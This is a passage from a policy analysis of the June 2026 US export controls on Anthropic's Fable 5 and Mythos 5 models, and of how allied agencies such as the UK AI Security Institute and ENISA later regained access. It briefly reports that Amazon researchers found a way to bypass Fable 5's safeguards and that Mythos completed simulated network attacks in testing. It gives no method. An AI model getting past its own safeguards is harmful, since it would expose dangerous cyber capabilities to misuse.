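No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the order canceled. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 law. Legion dropped the case after the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department can therefore try the same theory again. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. An executive order of June 2 had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, at least under its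 own voluntary testing scheme.

### The security case and the cost to defenders

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. He acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic said that the findings were minor and that the order was a misunderstanding.

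The order's value depended on how much Fable 5 would let a hostile intelligence service do that it could not do otherwise. Anthropic tested several other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could match the results in Amazon's report. If so, shutting down Fable 5 denied China very little of what that report described. The government's stronger argument is about the risk of a worse failure later. Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5, and a more serious failure of its safeguards could have exposed those abilities to anyone with an account. On that view, a short suspension while experts checked the safeguards would be reasonable.

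Outsiders cannot judge how likely such a failure was. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the risk, and the administration had been in a public dispute with the company since early 2026. Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation, but the government has not published that evaluation. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it weakens the case for the original order, because the old safeguards were in place on June 12.

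The concern about Fable 5 also does not explain why allied defenders lost Mythos 5. They were a small, known group, and Anthropic had deliberately given them a model with fewer safeguards. The order cut off American defenders too. Defense One reported that the National Security Agency's red teams, which simulate attacks to find weaknesses, lost Mythos because they had received it through Glasswing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than 100 cybersecurity and technology executives asked the government to lift the restrictions, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders".

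Nobody has published a count of flaws that went unrepaired because of the shutdown. Before Mythos 5 came out, Glasswing partners using an earlier version had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated serious or critical. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, which gave defenders a limited head start over attackers. The approved American organizations lost about 14 days of that period, or 4% to 8%. The EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It therefore lost at least 80 days, or 22% to 44%. The harm could be larger or smaller than these percentages of lost time, depending on which flaws attackers found first.

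The order may also have pushed some foreign customers toward other suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and advertised that anyone could download it and run it on their own hardware. They also cite a Japanese company that promised customers a powerful model without the risk of export controls. They describe these releases as responses to the order, but developers cannot train a model overnight, so the order could only have affected the releases' timing and advertising. Still, the companies were advertising against a real weakness of hosted access. An allied agency that relies on Mythos 5 can lose it in an evening, and the June 30 letter does not promise any notice.

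## Allied governments' access to frontier AI models since June 2026

Some allied governments kept waiting for Anthropic's models after the export controls ended on June 30. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get Mythos 5 until September. That month, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, did not get early access to Anthropic's newest model. It regained early access only after the White House changed its position. There still seems to be no public scheme through which allies can apply for access, so each government has had to negotiate with the companies, the White House or both.

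### Who had Mythos before June

Leading American developers voluntarily let AISI test their models before release, but it has no legal power to make them do so (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In April 2026 AISI tested Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's model. According to The Next Web, it was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, and did so in three of ten attempts. It also completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026).

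No EU body had similar access. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded it after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments rely on, The Next Web reported. OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesperson warned that once the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, the EU would make sure it received Mythos "if needed".

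Commission officials planned to meet Anthropic in San Francisco on May 28, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend, the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). ENISA could not start until the two sides agreed on secure arrangements in Europe, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. They seem not to have finished when the US order arrived on June 12. AISI's earlier testing of Anthropic's models probably explains part of its head start.

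### The British request and the G7 proposal

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), a repost of a New York Post story, says Starmer wanted the exemption to cover British nationals and companies. A US official called exempting any country, even a G7 ally, "completely illogical".

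The official had a point about such a broad request. Anthropic could not tell British users from others, so an exemption for British nationals would not have let it restore Fable 5 in Britain. An exemption for AISI and a few named agencies would have been much easier to apply. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had indicated they were more likely to lift the restriction worldwide than for one country, and they did lift it worldwide for Fable 5.

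The G7 summit opened in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, delegates discussed, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites three diplomatic sources. One said the partners could be countries or companies, and another expected no statement on the matter. The main argument for the scheme was that G7 countries could use the models to strengthen their defenses against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

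Leaders also met the heads of the AI companies, but the talks were inconclusive, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defense research institute. Ten days after the dinner discussions became public, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", all apparently American, for Mythos 5. The G7 proposal had produced no public criteria, list of countries or timetable.

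### Executive Order 14409

The term "trusted partners" was already in an executive order that Trump had signed on June 2. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text of Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a voluntary review of new models within 60 days. The review was to work as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities.
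2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order does not define "trusted partner" or mention allied governments. Elsewhere, when it discusses access for defenders, it gives American examples: federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. But it does not exclude foreigners, so a developer and the White House could agree to include AISI or ENISA.

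If they did, the ally would still get access after the government, whose 30 days run before any release to partners. Chatham House notes that the period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only 84 days after Mythos 5. At that pace, a 30-day wait would take up more than a third of the time before the next version, and an ally facing a 90-day wait would have received each model after its successor came out.

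### The White House's role from July

Anthropic and OpenAI originally chose their own early users. This had started to change by June 26, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6. At the government's request, the company gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington research group.

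In mid-July, CNBC reported that the White House had begun dictating which organizations could have the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the story, attributes the claim to two people familiar with the matter. A White House official told CNBC that it does not approve companies' releases. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 shows that the government at least asks for limits, and OpenAI had good reason to agree to them, having just seen Anthropic shut down two models.

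The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, roughly on schedule, but it was still secret in mid-October. The unknowns listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Companies were also confused, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approach an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in comments reported by PYMNTS.

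Ordinary export licensing is slow, but it gives an exporter a form to submit, a deadline and a decision. An ally seeking a frontier model has none of these and cannot tell whether it is waiting for the White House or the company. Nobody can calculate an average review time because there are no recorded applications.

### ENISA's three-month wait

Anthropic gave ENISA access to Mythos 5 in September, and the Commission confirmed it on September 10, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). The confirmation came 102 days after the weekend of Anthropic's offer. The export controls were in force for only 18 of those days, and 72 of the days came after the controls ended.

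At least two things may have caused the rest of the delay. Anthropic said in July that it was still working with the US government on access for international partners, and ENISA and Anthropic also had to settle the security arrangements they had begun discussing in June. It is unclear how much each contributed. Much of ENISA's wait was enrollment time, as the term is used for other schemes, and lifting a license requirement does not remove that.

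OpenAI's models reached ENISA with less trouble than Anthropic's. By September, the agency already had GPT-5.6-Cyber and was testing GPT-6 Astra alongside Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Both companies dealt with the same White House, so some of the difference probably came from Anthropic's own caution or its poor relations with the administration.

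When ENISA received Mythos 5, Anthropic already had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The EU's new enforcement powers had begun the month before, but there is no sign that the Commission used them. It attributed the access to "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic.

### US testing first

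Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organizations had received it. AISI could not test the model after launch either, because Anthropic had limited it to "a set of U.S. organizations", which also excluded Australia, Japan, Canada and every other ally. The AUKUS exemption lets approved British and Australian users receive some classified American military equipment without a license, but their governments could not get this model at launch.

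On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and described this as the policy for every new frontier model.

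It is unclear when the policy began. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 because of the White House's instruction. If so, the company must have received the instruction by September 1, more than three weeks before the press found out. Yet AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. Perhaps the instruction had not yet reached OpenAI, or US agencies had already finished their own tests of Astra. In the second case, AISI would still have had early access, but only after the US agencies.

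On October 11, The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. According to Butcher, this restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, also relies on The Telegraph. Reuters asked Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic for comment but got no immediate response. Neither account makes clear whether US agencies still test the models first.

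Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI regained access after 17 days, but they count from one press report to the other. AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 since its release, 40 days before the reversal became public, and the date it received that model, if it did, is not public. The known dates for the two European agencies are:

| Model and release date | AISI (UK) | ENISA (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Tested in April | Offered at the end of May |
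| Mythos 5, June 9 | Unclear | Access confirmed September 10 |
| Mythos 5.1, September 1 | Withheld before release | No access in mid-September |
| GPT-6 Astra, early September | Tested before release | Testing by September 10 |

It is harder to establish how long other allies waited. Some Australian organizations had joined Glasswing by June, and the June 12 shutdown cut them off along with everyone else. It is unclear when they got Mythos 5 back, or whether the Japanese, Australian or Canadian governments have had it at all.

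### The case for letting US agencies go first

The White House's reason makes sense for a model that finds software flaws, because each additional user gives attackers another chance to learn of a flaw before anyone has fixed it. The delay would also benefit allies to some extent, since European banks are protected too when an American company repairs widely used software, but it would not help protect systems that only Europeans use.

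This is a better reason for delaying a release to hundreds of companies than for delaying tests by one institute. AISI tests the models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and its findings are most useful while the developer can still act on them. Its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, the United States also loses something when AISI has to wait. US agencies could test a model at the same time as AISI and still delay its release to other users.

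Excluding AISI also does little to prevent theft, because a thief who can break into Anthropic does not need to go through a British testing team. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, told The Guardian that the AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute offers a different explanation. In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any UK strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The suspicion of foreign control seems exaggerated for AISI, which cannot block a release or demand a model. It is more justified for the EU's AI Office, which can require developers to provide access. RUSI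 notes that developers are wary of the office because it is a regulator.

### Proposals for a formal allied tier

RUSI argues that governments and companies should agree on published standards for access. It points out that "trusted partner" is a political label that does not specify what the partner may do with a model. It suggests applying ordinary security principles, such as giving each user only the access its task requires and ending that access when the task ends. It also asks whether 30 days is the minimum needed for a cyber review or just what the parties could agree on.

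In July the European Commission published an action plan to create structured ways of getting secure access to advanced models, according to the German Marshall Fund. The United States and the EU have also committed to pursue an agreement on recognizing each other's cybersecurity rules, which could be a starting point for talks about model access.

Such a tier could admit too many users if it covered whole countries, because every company in them would qualify, including any with close links to China. US officials reportedly had this concern about a South Korean telecommunications company with access to Mythos. Listing agencies by name would largely avoid the problem, and AISI and ENISA would be obvious first candidates. A provider can also cut off a hosted model within hours, so an agency's access would be easier to reverse than a shipment of hardware such as a radar.

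Speed is another difficulty. RUSI concedes that standards usually develop more slowly than governments impose security restrictions. It proposes starting with a shared vocabulary, minimum disclosure rules and published criteria for trusted status, and leaving formal standards for later. The AUKUS exemption took effect 254 days after the act that created it became law, about three times as long as Mythos 5 remained Anthropic's latest Mythos model. A tier would therefore have to cover future models automatically, because a separate negotiation for each one would finish too late.

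A tier would also limit Washington's freedom to favor some allies or withhold access as a bargaining tool, which may be why the G7 discussion produced no result. But Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* argues that the June order undermined the administration's own policy of spreading American AI abroad. After the order, some foreign governments doubted that they could depend on American AI, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A published promise of access would help reduce that doubt.

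### Allies' own capacity

At the G7 summit, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned about relying on a single provider for critical infrastructure. Using several American providers would be the cheapest protection, and it would have helped in June, when OpenAI's existing models kept working. ENISA later had OpenAI's models while it waited for Mythos 5. But the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and to hold models back from AISI, so a second American supplier protects an ally better against a dispute with one company than against a change in US policy.

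Some allies want models of their own. The UK has a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, and private investors are trying to raise another £1 billion for infrastructure. A group including the defense companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission has proposed measures to support European AI tools and computing infrastructure.

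These plans will not replace Mythos soon. The UK had no frontier model in June 2026, and a British one would probably still run on American chips. RUSI doubts that full independence is achievable and expects many countries to rely more on models that anyone can download, including Chinese ones. An agency can run such a model on its own computers, where the US government cannot switch it off. But the most capable closed models have at times been decisively better at offensive cyber tasks, so an agency defending against them may need access to them.

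Governments can also get better at testing other countries' models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to support a British industry of independent testers and to develop ways of verifying what AI systems do, so that the institute is useful even without early access. Several national institutes already use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. These skills would let Britain assess a model quickly once it had access, but they would not make an American company provide that access.

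Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, says that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and wants mandatory testing. A British law could require any company selling a model in the UK to submit it for testing before sale. That would give Anthropic a reason to refuse an informal White House request like the one in September. It would not help against a binding US order. Anthropic could then be unable to obey both governments, and might keep the model out of Britain. A testing law would also not cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer to British customers at launch.
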